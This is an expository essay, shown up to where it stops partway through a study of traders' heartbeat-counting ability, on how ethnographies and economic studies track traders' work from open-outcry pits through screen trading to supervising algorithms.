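# From Trader to Algorithm Supervisor: What Ethnographies of Trading Firms Show

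## The trader's job before and after automation

Traders buy and sell financial assets such as shares, bonds, currencies, and futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for a purchase or sale later. Some traders carry out orders for clients such as pension funds, and others trade with their firm's own money. Until the 1990s, people did nearly all of this work face to face on trading floors or over the telephone. Software now does most of the trading in many large markets, and much of the remaining traders' job is to set it up, watch it, and stop it when it goes wrong. Sociologists and anthropologists have observed and interviewed traders throughout this change. Their ethnographies, which are studies based on long periods spent with people at work, show in detail what traders still perceive and decide once a machine does the trading.

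The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2014), in *A Sociology of Algorithms*, distinguishes three configurations of a market. In the oldest, people deal directly with each other. In the second, the market is a computer system that brings supply and demand together, and people reach it through a screen, keyboard and mouse. In the most recent, the market is still a computer system, but most of the participants are algorithms. Following a single order through all three shows which parts of the work passed from the person to the machine.

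### One order in three settings

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 1,000 stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices.

In an open-outcry pit, where people agreed trades by shouting and hand signals, the fund telephoned a broker, and a clerk at the edge of the floor passed the order to a colleague in the pit. This floor broker called out a price and a quantity, with a palm turned inward to signal buying. Another trader answered with a shout or a nod, and each wrote the trade on a card. Telephones carried the order in, display boards showed the latest prices, and computers helped clerks reconcile the cards afterwards. Only people chose the price, the moment and the other party, and the broker judged all three partly from the noise and faces of the crowd.

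A screen trader, who trades by hand through a computer, watches an order book instead of a crowd of traders. The order book is an exchange's electronic list of unfilled orders to buy and sell, ranked by price. *Material Signals* (MacKenzie 2018) reproduces one for shares in Astoria Financial, a New York savings institution, on the Nasdaq exchange at about noon on October 21, 2011. The best bid, or highest price a buyer in the book would pay, was $7.74, for 192 shares. The best offer, or lowest price a seller would accept, was $7.75, for 488 shares. A trader who wanted 600 shares at once could send an order to buy at $7.75. The matching engine, the exchange software that maintains the book, would pair that order with the 488 shares and leave a bid for the remaining 112 in the book. Traders say that an order "takes" when it trades against one already in the book and "makes" when it stays there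 for someone else to trade against. Making gets a better price, but the order may never trade.

A screen trader handling the pension fund's order of 1,000 futures still decides how much of it to show, at what price, and how long to wait while reading the changing figures on the screen. The machine ranks the orders, matches them and confirms the trade. Traders no longer negotiate, and in share trading they no longer know who is on the other side.

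Often it is a market maker, a trader or firm that quotes both a buying and a selling price and earns the difference, called the spread. At the Astoria prices the spread was one cent, so a market maker who bought 1,000 shares at $7.74 and sold 1,000 at $7.75 would earn $10. Until the market maker sells the shares, it has a position, the net amount that a firm owns or owes at a given moment, and risks a loss. If the price falls five cents, it loses $50, five times what it would have earned by selling at $7.75.

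On an automated desk, the broker hands the fund's order to a trading algorithm, software that decides on orders, places them, or both, without a person approving each one. The trader picks the algorithm and sets its parameters, the settings a person can change without rewriting the code. One common type keeps its purchases to a fixed proportion of all trading in the contract. If the trader sets that proportion at a tenth, the algorithm measures the trading volume over, say, the past minute and sends small orders to keep to that proportion, until it has bought all 1,000 contracts. Market participants call the fund's order the "parent" and the small ones its "children". The seller may well be another firm's market-making algorithm. That algorithm's supervising trader (the person who sets, watches, adjusts and stops it) may have chosen the width of its spread and its largest permitted position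 hours earlier. The individual trade goes through without either trader approving it, and possibly without either noticing it.

MacKenzie found his Astoria example on the screen of a man who was testing software of this kind. When MacKenzie asked what the symbol "AF" stood for, the man did not know, and he had not realized that his algorithm was trading Astoria shares. One test is weak evidence about awareness, and the company's name may hardly matter to someone checking whether the software splits an order properly. Still, a broker in a pit would almost certainly have known what he was buying.

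### What trading algorithms do

The pension fund's software is an execution algorithm. It has a fixed quantity to buy, and its users judge it by the price it gets, often against a benchmark such as the volume-weighted average price of all trades over the period. Its designers try to hide the order because a large buyer pushes the price up. Other firms run software that looks for large buyers, to buy ahead of them and sell to them at a profit.

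A market-making algorithm keeps bids and offers in the book rather than filling a set quantity, and its owners want many small gains from the spread without a large position. Firms also run algorithms that trade on their own account in other ways, such as by predicting the next price change or using a price difference between two exchanges. The distinction between these and market making is loose. MacKenzie classes both as proprietary trading because the firm risks its own money, and market makers' algorithms also predict prices.

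The two sorts of proprietary algorithm often react to the same event. In MacKenzie's example, the price of a share-index future in Chicago suddenly jumps. Taking algorithms in New Jersey rush to buy the corresponding shares at the old price, while market-making algorithms rush to cancel their old offers before anyone can accept them. A market maker told MacKenzie that the firm's need for speed was "almost without exception defensive in nature". By October 2016, according to another interviewee, an algorithm had to respond to the simpler signals in under a millionth of a second. No supervising trader can react that fast, so the trader can only choose the settings beforehand, and change them or stop the algorithm afterwards.

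Races like this are typical of high-frequency trading (HFT), a term with no single agreed definition. A working group that advised the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator of American futures markets, presented one in October 2012. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) put it out for public comment. It has four parts:

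1. algorithms that make decisions, or that initiate, generate, route or execute orders, "for each individual transaction without human direction";
2. technology that keeps response times to a minimum, including co-location, which means placing a firm's computers in the same building as the exchange's;
3. high-speed connections to markets for entering orders;
4. recurring high rates of messages (orders, quotes or cancellations) on some objective measure, such as the ratio of cancelled orders to completed ones.

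The definition rules out human direction only of "each individual transaction", so a firm can meet it even if a person adjusts its algorithms all day. HFT is also only one form of automated trading. The pension fund's execution algorithm, for example, may run for hours without human help and still not count as HFT.

### How far automation has gone

Automation took decades. In 1971 Nasdaq began to display share dealers' quotes electronically, but the dealers still closed their trades by telephone. Almost all US share trading needed a person's direct involvement until the mid-1990s. Screens and electronic order books spread during the 1990s. Island, a share-trading venue of that decade, sent out every change to its order book as a separate electronic message, which gave algorithms data they could process.

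High-frequency trading (HFT) dates from the 1990s and grew large in the 2000s. Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016), in *Cultures of High-Frequency Trading*, attribute part of that growth to regulation. New rules in the United States in 2005 and the European Union in 2007 ended the dominance of the old exchanges and spread trading in the same share across many venues, more than people could efficiently compare prices across. Trading also became faster. At CME, the Chicago futures exchange group, the round trip for a trade fell from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 in 2011, while a person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a change on a screen. More recently, firms have added artificial intelligence to their trading software, and ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, covered this in a briefing for national supervisors of algorithmic trading.

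Figures for the extent of automation measure different things. Electronic trading includes people entering orders by hand, so its share is larger than that of automated trading, and HFT is only a part of automated trading. The best official count covers futures and comes from *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts 2019), a paper by two CFTC staff members that separates automated from manual orders in CME's transaction records. Its figures for the separate product groups add up to an automated share of about 70 percent of all volume between November 2016 and October 2018, against about 65 percent in the previous two years. People trading by hand on the electronic system accounted for another 26 percent, and the pits and privately arranged block trades for less than 4 percent. The automated share varied even within a single contract. In the E-mini S&P 500, a future on an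 index of large American companies, software generated 77 percent of the volume in ordinary trades but 32 percent in trades that combined several contracts.

Shares are harder to count, since public data do not reveal whether a person or an algorithm placed an order. For the United States, MacKenzie relies on estimates by market observers. For Europe, ESMA studied 100 stocks from nine countries and got widely different answers from different methods, as a law firm's summary, CMS's *ESMA* (2014), reports. In currency trading the newest broad figure comes from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. It counts electronic trading of every kind, and the BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025) describes the share as virtually unchanged since the previous survey three years earlier. Traders still use the telephone and other "voice" methods for large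 trades and for contracts with unusual terms. Voice trades made directly with a dealer were a quarter of the total, according to the trade publication The Full FX's *A More Electronic FX Market?*

| Market | What the figure counts | Share of trading | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | HFT | About half | 2015 | MacKenzie |
| EU shares (sample) | HFT | 24 to 43% | May 2013 | CMS |
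| CME currency futures | Automated orders | 84.4% | Nov. 2016 to Oct. 2018 | Haynes and Roberts |
| CME share-index futures | Automated orders | 73.7% | Same | Same |
| CME interest-rate futures | Automated orders | 71.2% | Same | Same |
| CME metals futures | Automated orders | 67.6% | Same | Same |
| CME energy futures | Automated orders | 66.5% | Same | Same |
| CME agricultural futures | Automated orders | 55.5% | Same | Same |
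| Currencies, worldwide | All electronic trading, including by hand | 59% | April 2025 | BIS |
| Currencies, immediate delivery | HFT | About a tenth | 2016 | MacKenzie |
| US government bonds, newest issues | HFT | About half | 2014 | MacKenzie |
| US government bonds, older issues | HFT | Little | 2014 | MacKenzie |

The estimates for shares and bonds are more than ten years old, so they are most useful as a sign of which markets automated early.

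More recent evidence on speed comes from Jones and Houston (2026), who work for the exchange operators LSEG and CME and gave a European Central Bank contact group figures for two leading currency platforms, EBS Market and LSEG Matching. The median order from a bank stayed in the book for 290 seconds on EBS and 181 on LSEG Matching, compared with 2.95 and 1.64 seconds for non-banks, a group that includes the HFT firms. Risk.net's *Bank vs non-bank* describes what this meant on April 30, 2026, when the Bank of Japan intervened and the dollar fell from 159.35 to 155.50 yen in about two hours. Non-banks renewed their quotes continuously around the moving price and cancelled them within seconds, while banks had bids waiting all the way down. Banks use algorithms too, so how long an order lasts does not measure automation. It does affect supervision, because a person who can see a single two-second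 order has no time to judge each one in a steady stream of them.

### Bystander or supervisor

Automation's effect on the trader can be read in two ways. One reading is that it leaves the trader a bystander. Johnson and colleagues, whose 2012 analysis of prices from 2006 to 2011 MacKenzie discusses, identified many crashes and spikes too short for anyone to intervene in, and inferred that markets had become an "all-machine ecology". Lange and colleagues argue that people in HFT have less access to the market because so much technology stands between them and it, and that they often lose their grip on their own tools. Similarly, one of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a person can honestly describe what an algorithm is doing and be wrong, because of a mistake in measuring it.

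MacKenzie calls the claims about an all-machine market suggestive rather than definitive. Another reason for caution is that, although no person can act during a price spike that lasts 25 milliseconds, settings someone chose an hour or a week earlier may have helped to cause it.

The other reading is that automation has made the trader more involved, but in a different task. The CFTC says that human controls have in many cases moved "upstream" to the design of systems and "downstream" to their management. Designers must work out which market conditions an algorithm could meet and what it may do in each. Operators must be ready to step in when conditions fall outside that range, when the strategy needs changing, or when the software seems to be malfunctioning, and they must decide quickly while taking in a lot of information about several fast markets. That is a demanding job, arguably more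 so than clicking on prices. But this is a regulator's account of what operators must be able to do, and only observation can establish whether they manage it.

The disagreement is about how much supervising traders are aware of and how much residual discretion they have, meaning the choices they can still make that change what the firm trades. A trader who follows the market closely and is free to widen the spread or cut the position limit still takes part in trading, however fast the individual trades are, while one who watches the same screens but needs a programmer's consent for every change is nearly a bystander. At some firms, much of the authority over trading has moved to other staff.

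## What traders sensed in the pits and what was lost

A broker in a pit usually knew who was selling to him and how nervous the seller looked. The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom studied that knowledge firsthand for *Out of the Pits* (2006). She carried orders as a runner on the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade (CBOT) in the late 1990s and trained as a screen trader in London in 2000. MacKenzie, who visited the CBOT floor in 1999 and 2000, added his own observations in his review of her book for the London Review of Books.

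### Reading a pit

A pit was a ring of steps leading down to a centre, so that everyone in it could see and hear everyone else. Traders stood according to rank. Brokers with large customer orders, and traders rich enough to take the other side of those orders, stood on the top step. No rule kept beginners off it, but the others would have shoved them back down into what they called the "soup". The direction of a shout therefore hinted at the size of the order behind it.

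Height helped traders see and be seen, so some wore platform heels to gain an inch or two, but then tripped on the steps. Traders watched for fidgeting, a sign of fear, and listened for voices rising from what Zaloom calls "controlled loud" to "panic loud". They noticed when a broker who worked for a big, predictable customer walked in. Some chose which pit to trade in by its noise, according to *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading* (Parikh and Lohse, 1995), a paper on designing a better trading screen.

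Memory mattered because the only record of a trade was two handwritten cards, one from each side. MacKenzie was told that CBOT clerks found mismatches in as many as 5 to 10 percent of cases. The two sides usually settled these by splitting the difference. A dishonest trader could deny a trade that had turned against him and throw away his card. Few did, because other traders would remember and could refuse to deal with him simply by not meeting his eye. Traders and brokers who had long known each other also exchanged favours. A trader might accept a probable loss to help a broker fill a customer's order, and expect good orders from that broker later.

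In a 1977 article that Parikh and Lohse quote, Leo Melamed, who led the rival Chicago Mercantile Exchange, described how one trader's arrival at a pit could set off a lot of trading. Trader A, who has been buying heavily, walks up after half an hour of falling prices. Trader B has bet on a fall, expects A to buy again, and buys at once to protect his profit. Trader C is holding contracts at a loss, expects A to sell out, and sells first. D buys one or two contracts, hoping to resell them seconds later, and E, unsure what A will do, hurries to cover a risk he had meant to carry for another thirty seconds. A may then leave without trading. Melamed argued that such reactions kept the market active and that no computer could reproduce them. In his example, which is imaginary, B and C expect opposite things from A, so a cue can start a lot of trading without showing anyone where the price is going.

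### Tuning the body to the market, then to the algorithm

The traders Zaloom studied said they had to adjust body and mind to the market, and called complete absorption being "in the zone". Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange (2015), in *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms*, compare this state with work at high-frequency firms. They borrow the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that a person can use the body as a metronome for outside rhythms. They argue that pit traders tried to merge the body's rhythm with the market's.

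Absorption also exposed traders to the crowd's excitement, which investment manuals of the 1920s and 1930s warned was contagious. Humphrey Neill, who wrote one of them, advised investors to record price movements with pad and pencil so they could follow the market without getting carried away. If Neill was right, a trader who felt the mood of a pit might only have been picking up other people's mistakes.

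To study high-frequency trading, the three researchers interviewed 22 current or former traders and more than 40 other people in the business, and followed a Wall Street firm for six weeks in spring 2014. The trading rooms were quiet. One trader hardly looked at the screens showing the order book. He had six more showing his algorithms' operations, their code and various graphs. Many traders carried a phone application that warned them of abnormalities, and they often broke off interviews to "check the algo". Borch and colleagues conclude that these traders tune their bodies to their algorithms, and to the market only through the algorithms.

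The comparison's evidence about the pits is weaker. It comes from Zaloom's work, the manuals, and *The Pit*, a 1903 novel by Frank Norris in which a broker's clerk can feel the wheat market at his fingertips. The novel shows how Americans pictured a gifted trader, and perhaps how traders liked to picture themselves.

Most of the bodily cues disappeared when trading moved from the pit to the screen, before it moved to algorithms. A futures trader in 2000 saw two coloured bars, blue for bids and red for offers, with a changing quantity at each price. Traders could not see or hear the people behind the orders, and nobody had to earn a place on the top step. Because the orders were anonymous, a trader could no longer reward an honest partner or shut out a cheat. Zaloom's colleagues in London learned to find traces of individual traders in the numbers, but many people from the floor never adapted.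 Freddie, a veteran of London's futures pits, reckoned that 40 percent of his friends there had tried screen trading and that about 85 percent of those had given up. In his own best recent month on the screen, he had made £800. Joshua Geller, who managed and trained traders at the same firm, expected 5 to 10 percent to succeed. These figures are guesses, and they don't show how much of the failure came from missing the old cues and how much from losing a favoured place in the crowd.

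### Artificial pit noise

Some former floor traders bought MarketSound, software introduced in 1999, to replace the sounds of the pit. It turned an exchange's data into voices that read out prices over a background roar. The roar grew louder with bigger trades and heavier volume. The software was meant to give electronic traders a feel for the market while they looked away from their screens, according to WatersTechnology's *Marketsound Reproduces Open Outcry Atmosphere, Reducing Visual Overload*. A companion program, Virtual Pit, added the sounds of people shuffling about, talking and occasionally yelling.

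The Wall Street Journal article *Traders Are All Over, But for the Shouting, Some Use Software* (2006) described MarketSound's users. Jim Oliff, a Chicago broker, had left the pit after 22 years and a seventh operation on his vocal cords. He missed the surge of energy that came with a big price move, though not the yelling, and he found even an imitation "extremely comforting". Goldenberg Hehmeyer, the trading firm that bought MarketSound's maker in 2003, said that more than 100 clients had used the program. One office played the noise through loudspeakers strapped to the ceiling, and the telephone-sales company next door complained for months before moving out.

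Larry Gazette, who helped create MarketSound, complained that it played only one market at a time, and some traders told him it could not keep up with the speed of trading. Seyfert's *Automation and Affect*, a study based on fieldwork at automated trading firms, treats this kind of noise as an atmosphere that helped floor traders immerse themselves in the market rather than as a source of information. That seems right, since the software generated its roar from trades and prices the user could already see, whereas people in a real pit shouted before they traded and sometimes without trading at all.

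### What the noise predicted

Coval and Shumway, in *Is Sound Just Noise?* (2001), tested whether the extra shouting carried information. They point out that pit traders could do business with hand signals alone, so shouting was worth the effort mainly for someone in a hurry. Shouting helped because people in a busy pit often traded with whoever they noticed first. If a pit was loud when few trades were going through, many traders were probably anxious to deal before conditions got worse.

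The two economists pointed a microphone from a 20-foot tower at the edge of the CBOT's Treasury bond pit into the crowd of more than 400 people. They recorded the sound level every second on 46 trading days between May and September 1998. After removing the normal daily pattern, in which the pit was loudest at the open and the close, they tested whether a rise in sound predicted what happened next. Their model accounted for recent price changes, trading volume, movements in a share-index future and the time of day.

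The price moved by at least two ticks (a tick is the smallest permitted step) in 3.70 percent of minutes. A rise in sound of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the sound level varied, raised the chance of such a move in the next minute to 4.33 percent. That is a relative increase of 17 percent, but an absolute increase of less than one percentage point. It somewhat overstates the typical effect, because the sound level usually changed by less than one standard deviation from one minute to the next. Based on the study's coefficients, a typical one-minute change would raise the chance to about 4.1 percent.

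Noise also preceded a thinner market, in which each order moves the price further. When outside customers bought a net 389 contracts, the price rose about 0.11 ticks after an ordinary minute and 0.15 after a loud one. Two other results were weak. Customers' share of trading rose by about half a percentage point after the pit got louder. A trader with 1,000 contracts to sell accepted a price $3.91 worse per contract when the pit was loud, compared with $2.01 otherwise, on contracts worth roughly $120,000 each.

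The data were messy. The recorder's clock drifted by a few seconds a day, which Coval and Shumway corrected by finding the opening and closing bells in the recording. The exchange had reconstructed the times of trades from handwritten cards, and suspiciously many fell exactly on the minute. Still, the results held when they shifted the sound by an extra minute and when they dropped the periods around 148 scheduled news announcements. The noise in this one pit therefore probably contained information that recent prices and volumes did not.

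It is less certain whether traders used it. The best hint comes from 1997, when the CBOT moved to a new trading floor that left a 25-foot gap between the bond pit and the pit for ten-year Treasury notes. Traders in the note pit complained that they had lost their feel for the bonds. The exchange gave them monitors showing live video of the bond pit, but nobody used them.

The study also did not compare a pit with a screen. Pit traders could directly see only the quantities on offer at the current best prices, while an electronic order book also shows orders waiting at other prices. Screen traders may therefore have been able to see the thinning of the market that pit traders heard. Coval and Shumway doubt that the book is an adequate substitute, because it holds only part of what people would buy or sell at each price. Customers were less attached to the pits. By April 1998 an electronic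 German exchange had taken 81 percent of the trade in German government bond futures, which were also traded in a London pit. A Bank of England working paper that Coval and Shumway cite found that spreads were generally lower on the electronic market, although trading tended to return to the pit when prices were volatile.

### New York without its floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated its trading but kept a floor. The sociologists Daniel Beunza and Yuval Millo call this "blended automation", in which algorithms work alongside brokers and market makers who can still talk to each other and step in. The clearest case is the auction that opens or closes the day's trading in a share, in which the exchange collects orders and executes them together at one price. Each share has a designated market maker (DMM), a role that replaced the specialist. According to the NYSE's own *DMMs Return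 to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021), DMMs on the floor can run an auction by hand and add human judgement in difficult cases.

Brokers make a similar case for themselves. In Fortune's *A day in the quiet life of a NYSE floor trader* (2013), a broker named Polcari says that a computer will carry out a mistaken order, while he would tell the customer that it looked wrong. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and this kind of check depends more on an experienced person than on a trading floor.

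The pandemic allowed a test of whether floor trading matters, because the NYSE suspended it on March 23, 2020, while trading continued electronically. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE shares with matched shares on Nasdaq, which has no floor, before and after that date. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Spreads on the NYSE shares widened relative to the Nasdaq shares, and pricing errors, the short-lived gaps between a share's trading price and its estimated underlying value, grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when setting a price is least routine.

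Share prices were already plummeting when the NYSE floor closed in March 2020, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported, so the effect of the closure is hard to isolate. If the pandemic hit companies listed on the NYSE differently from their Nasdaq matches, some of the measured effect has nothing to do with people on a floor. Brogaard and colleagues also examined two partial reopenings, which provide a useful check because neither coincided with the first shock. They concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

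A rival explanation, at least for the close, is that NYSE floor brokers are useful partly because they have an exclusive order type, the D-Order. Hu and Murphy's *Vestigial Tails?*, a study of floor brokers at the close, cites the exchange's documents on it. Comparing days with and without a floor cannot by itself separate the effect of the D-Order from that of the conversation.

In May 2020 the exchange released its own study, which credited floor traders with saving investors millions of dollars a day. Yet the closure had not reduced its market share much, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* Perhaps few customers missed the floor, or perhaps they had nowhere better to send their orders for the closing auction.

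### Knowledge as privilege

Floor traders gained much of their knowledge at other people's expense. A trader who glimpsed a large order on its way into the pit could act on it before the customer's broker did. A friendly broker might signal with a small hand movement whether his orders for the last seconds of the day were mostly to buy or to sell. The rules required brokers to deal with the first trader to respond, but MacKenzie compares brokers to busy waiters, who can easily avoid seeing someone. The London Review of Books essay also reports that many traders had fathers or uncles in the pits and that nearly all were men. The London managers Zaloom studied, some of whom had learned to trade in Chicago, regarded the Chicago pits as destructive cliques that excluded able people because of their sex or ethnic background.

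Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange had an even stronger position, because they handled customers' orders and could also trade for their own firms. In March 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the exchange that they had traded ahead of customers or needlessly placed themselves between buyers and sellers.

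This history is a bigger problem for Coval and Shumway's study than for the one by Brogaard and colleagues. A pension fund on the telephone couldn't hear the noise in the bond pit, so the predictive signal that Coval and Shumway found in it may have been worth money only to floor traders. Brogaard and colleagues measured spreads, which customers pay. A former floor trader's sense of loss is much weaker evidence, because he lost the information and the privilege at the same time.

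## How dealers read a market on screens

Before screens, currency dealers at banks traded by telephone and telex rather than in a pit, and they spent most of their time finding out who was willing to deal and at what price. In 1973 the news agency Reuters launched Monitor, a computer system that displayed mainly news and prices. Its next system started in 1981 with 145 subscribing institutions in nine countries. It also let dealers trade through the screen, and a deal then took two to four seconds.

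The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina and Urs Bruegger, a former trader, studied how dealers worked with these screens. For *Global Microstructures* (2002), Bruegger spent 12 months in 1996 with the traders of a large bank in Zurich, taking part in the floor's activities 60 percent of the time. From 1997, he and Knorr Cetina observed the floor together for 36 full days. They also recorded 90 tapes of interviews and analysed 100 records of typed conversations between dealers. They found the same systems and habits at a second Zurich bank. Dealers told them trading floors were so alike that a trader could fly to another city and start work at once, but the researchers themselves observed trading only in Zurich.

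### The market as a display

The dealers sat close together but faced their screens, which put them almost back to back. They watched the market on the screens and kept track of the room by listening to colleagues' cries and shouted questions.

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger argue that the market existed on the screens themselves, unlike weather, which would happen without a weather map. A price on a dealer's screen was an offer to trade or the record of a deal, and dealers on several continents reacted to it by trading, which produced the next price. Without the screens, dealers would have made many separate telephone calls and had no single market to watch. The argument is convincing about prices but less so about what moves them, since a central bank sets interest rates whether or not a screen displays them.

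Knorr Cetina later called such displays "scopic media", from the Greek word for looking. They gather events from many places onto one display, where everyone watching can respond to the same thing. By telephone, each dealer learns only what his own contacts pass along. The Zurich bank's internal bulletin board is a small example of a scopic medium. At 2:24 one morning, someone in Tokyo posted a rumour that the French central bank was already in the market, and the bank's dealers in other cities could read the same line.

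She calls the resulting setting a "synthetic situation". People far apart respond to each other and to a shared display almost as if they were in one room. The information that makes up the situation goes stale unless someone keeps renewing it. Dealers therefore ate lunch at their desks and asked a colleague to watch the screen if they had to step out. Options traders, whose contracts last for weeks or months, handed their accounts each evening to colleagues in the next time zone and discussed their plans by telephone, so somebody was always watching.

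### A deal in twenty seconds

On November 25, 1996, a dealer in London typed a message to the Zurich bank asking for a price on $10 million against Swiss francs, without saying whether he wanted to buy or sell. The Zurich dealer typed "6267", the final digits of two prices. He would buy dollars at 1.4062 francs each and sell them at 1.4067. The London dealer typed "67" to buy the $10 million for 14.067 million francs. The Zurich dealer's spread on the deal was worth 5,000 francs. Exchanges like this took 20 seconds or less.

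Dealers followed strict customs in these brief typed exchanges. The caller hid his intention in order to get a fair price. The other dealer had to honour his quote if the caller accepted within about two seconds, even if the quote was a mistake. Dealers also expected each other to quote prices when it was inconvenient. A traders' association printed one exchange as an example in its code of conduct. A dealer who had just agreed an option on ten million francs asked for a price in German marks. When he got none, he complained about the lack of reciprocity, cancelled the first deal and declared the relationship finished. The favours and grudges of the pits had evidently survived in this market, where dealers typed to people they knew.

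Dealers also gossiped over the same system. A Zurich trader told a contact at another firm that his floor was buying about 150 million marks, that the price looked too high to him, and that he thought another Swiss bank was selling. A price display would not have shown the contact any of this. These dealers learned much of what they knew about other people's intentions through conversation, which matters for later markets where the orders on the screen are anonymous.

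### The pull of the screen

Dealers wanted to keep watching the market, and some bought small handheld Reuters screens after they left the job. In *The Market as an Object of Attachment*, Knorr-Cetina and Bruegger (2000) use traders' bond with the market to ask whether people still respond more readily to other people than to anything else around them.

*The Derivative World* (Zaloom, 2010) describes a similar absorption among traders in London. One was so fixed on his screen that he ignored the pain in his clicking finger until acute tendonitis sent him to a surgeon. Another called the market a "living thing" that a disciplined trader could become part of.

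Money explains some of this attachment. A Zurich trader's yearly bonus was often several times his salary, and he had his own positions to worry about. The handheld screens are better evidence of attachment to the market itself, because the people who bought them no longer had a bonus to earn, though some may still have had private investments to follow.

### "The Germans" and "Chicago"

The London firm where Zaloom trained, which she calls Perkins Silver, traded mainly German government bond futures. Its recruits spent their mornings in class and their afternoons on simulated markets, and a manager advised them to play video games. They also had to train their fingers, because the left mouse button added an order to the bids or offers already waiting, while the right button traded against them at once. A trader who pressed the wrong button ended up with the opposite of the position he wanted,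 and even experienced traders sometimes cried out that they had "fat-fingered" it.

The orders on these screens were anonymous, so traders imagined who was behind them. In *Humming the Wedding March*, a draft of his review of Zaloom's book, MacKenzie gives the example of the total quantity at one price jumping from 471 to 971. Traders took a large, round change like that as a sign that a big player had arrived. They also looked for the "spoofer", someone who places large orders he does not want to fill, so that others will think the price is about to move. A trader who thought he had found one could trade in the same direction and profit from the false impression. A riskier option was to sell to the spoofer and wait for him to lose his nerve or run out of money.

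Zaloom found that her colleagues assigned personalities to whole groups of competitors. From 7:00 a.m. until 1:00 p.m. they believed they were trading mostly against "the Germans", whom they thought inflexible and suspected of getting inside information from the German central bank. At 1:00 p.m. "Chicago" arrived, which they admired for its aggression. Several of the firm's best traders did not come in until then. The traders occasionally heard a competitor's real name over a loudspeaker connected to the Chicago bond pit. When the voice announced that the investment bank Merrill Lynch was selling, they responded with mock surprise, because Merrill always seemed to be selling.

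Nobody checked these stories against the identities of the people trading, and the ones about the Germans look a lot like ordinary national prejudice. Traders could still profit from a story that was wrong about people's temperament if it led them to expect a real pattern, such as the afternoon rise in volume reported by traders who preferred those hours.

Traders also had ways to test their impressions of the market. *Valuation on financial markets*, by Lange and von Scheve, describes the "morning test" from Zaloom's earlier work. A trader placed a small order to sell and watched whether the bids and offers shifted. If the market absorbed the order without moving, he concluded that buyers had strong convictions. The test gave him some evidence of the market's mood, although one small order is weak evidence about a whole market.

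### What the room knew

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger thought the screen was making the physical setting less relevant. Daniel Beunza and David Stark disagreed after making 60 half-day visits over more than two years to the Wall Street trading room of an international bank. Its traders practised arbitrage, which means looking for two related securities whose prices do not fit together, then buying one and selling the other. In *Tools of the Trade*, Beunza and Stark (2004) found that traders who all had the same data and formulas gained an advantage by interpreting them together.

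Bob, who managed the room's 160 staff, banned stacked monitors so that traders could see each other. He moved each person to a new seat about every six months because he thought people who had sat together would keep helping each other. He had a corner office but worked at an ordinary desk in the middle of the room, where he could sense the mood. Traders also learned things from talk that their screens did not show. No single screen showed the prices of convertible bonds (bonds that the holder can exchange for shares), so the traders who bet on company mergers learned about them from the convertible bond desk nearby. When someone at the desk that lent and borrowed shares swore loudly, the merger traders took it as a sign that one of their deals might be in trouble.

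The most detailed case began on January 25, 2001, when Investors Group announced a bid for Mackenzie Financial. Mackenzie's shareholders could choose cash or Investors Group shares, and the cash was worth more. One desk reasoned that Mackenzie's directors and senior managers would not take the cash, because selling out would look bad. The desk planned to borrow their shares, choose the cash, use it to buy shares, and return those to the lenders. The risk was that too few shareholders would choose cash. Investors Group had limited the cash available, so if most shareholders chose it, everyone would receive part of the payment in shares, which the desk could use to repay its loans. If few did, the desk would have to buy all the shares at a very high price.

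The traders therefore had to predict whether thousands of shareholders would choose cash or stock. They looked up the twenty largest on a Bloomberg data terminal and judged that the biggest, the fund manager Fidelity with 13 percent, would take the cash because it had a duty to maximize its clients' returns. They could not predict what the hedge funds that specialized in mergers would do, so Josh, who ran the desk, leaned over and shouted "Cash or stock?" to the bank's own merger traders. They shouted back that they were taking cash, and Josh's team correctly concluded that the hedge funds would too.

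This is good evidence that a trading room can supply information that terminals and formulas lack. The evidence that the seating plan made money is weaker. Beunza and Stark report that the room earned well above the industry average, but they had no similar room with fixed seats and high monitors to compare it with. Their disagreement with Knorr Cetina and Bruegger is also smaller than it sounds, because the Zurich dealers listened to their colleagues all day. A dealer who trades one currency pair every few seconds probably needs the room's information less than someone building a merger bet over several weeks.

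Few managers seem to have copied Bob's rule about monitors. A later ethnography, *Why would you buy an electric car on jetski friday*, describes an options trading room where seven men sat with their backs to each other in front of stacks of screens.

### Heartbeats and gut feeling

Traders often credit good decisions to gut feeling. Lange and von Scheve interviewed 20 German traders and fund managers and spent ten days on a trading floor. They found that people used their own feelings to imagine how the market was about to move, and also read their colleagues' emotions. Such accounts show that traders value these feelings, but not how often the feelings are right.

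Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, examined whether interoception, the sensing of signals from inside one's own body, could be a physical basis for traders' success. They tested 18 male traders at a London hedge fund who bought and sold futures, holding them for anything from seconds to a few hours. The paper calls this high-frequency trading, but these men made their own split-second decisions rather than supervising algorithms.

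Each trader sat at rest and silently counted his heartbeats, without touching his pulse, over six periods of 25 to 50 seconds. A perfect count scored 100, and someone who counted 30 of 40 beats would score about 71. The traders averaged 78.2, compared with 66.9 for 48 men of similar age, mostly students, who had taken the same test in other studies. Among the 16 traders with usable figures, the score accounted for 27 percent of the variation in average daily profit over the previous year. Scores also rose with experience, averaging 68.7 for traders with up to four years in the markets and 85.3 for those with more than eight.

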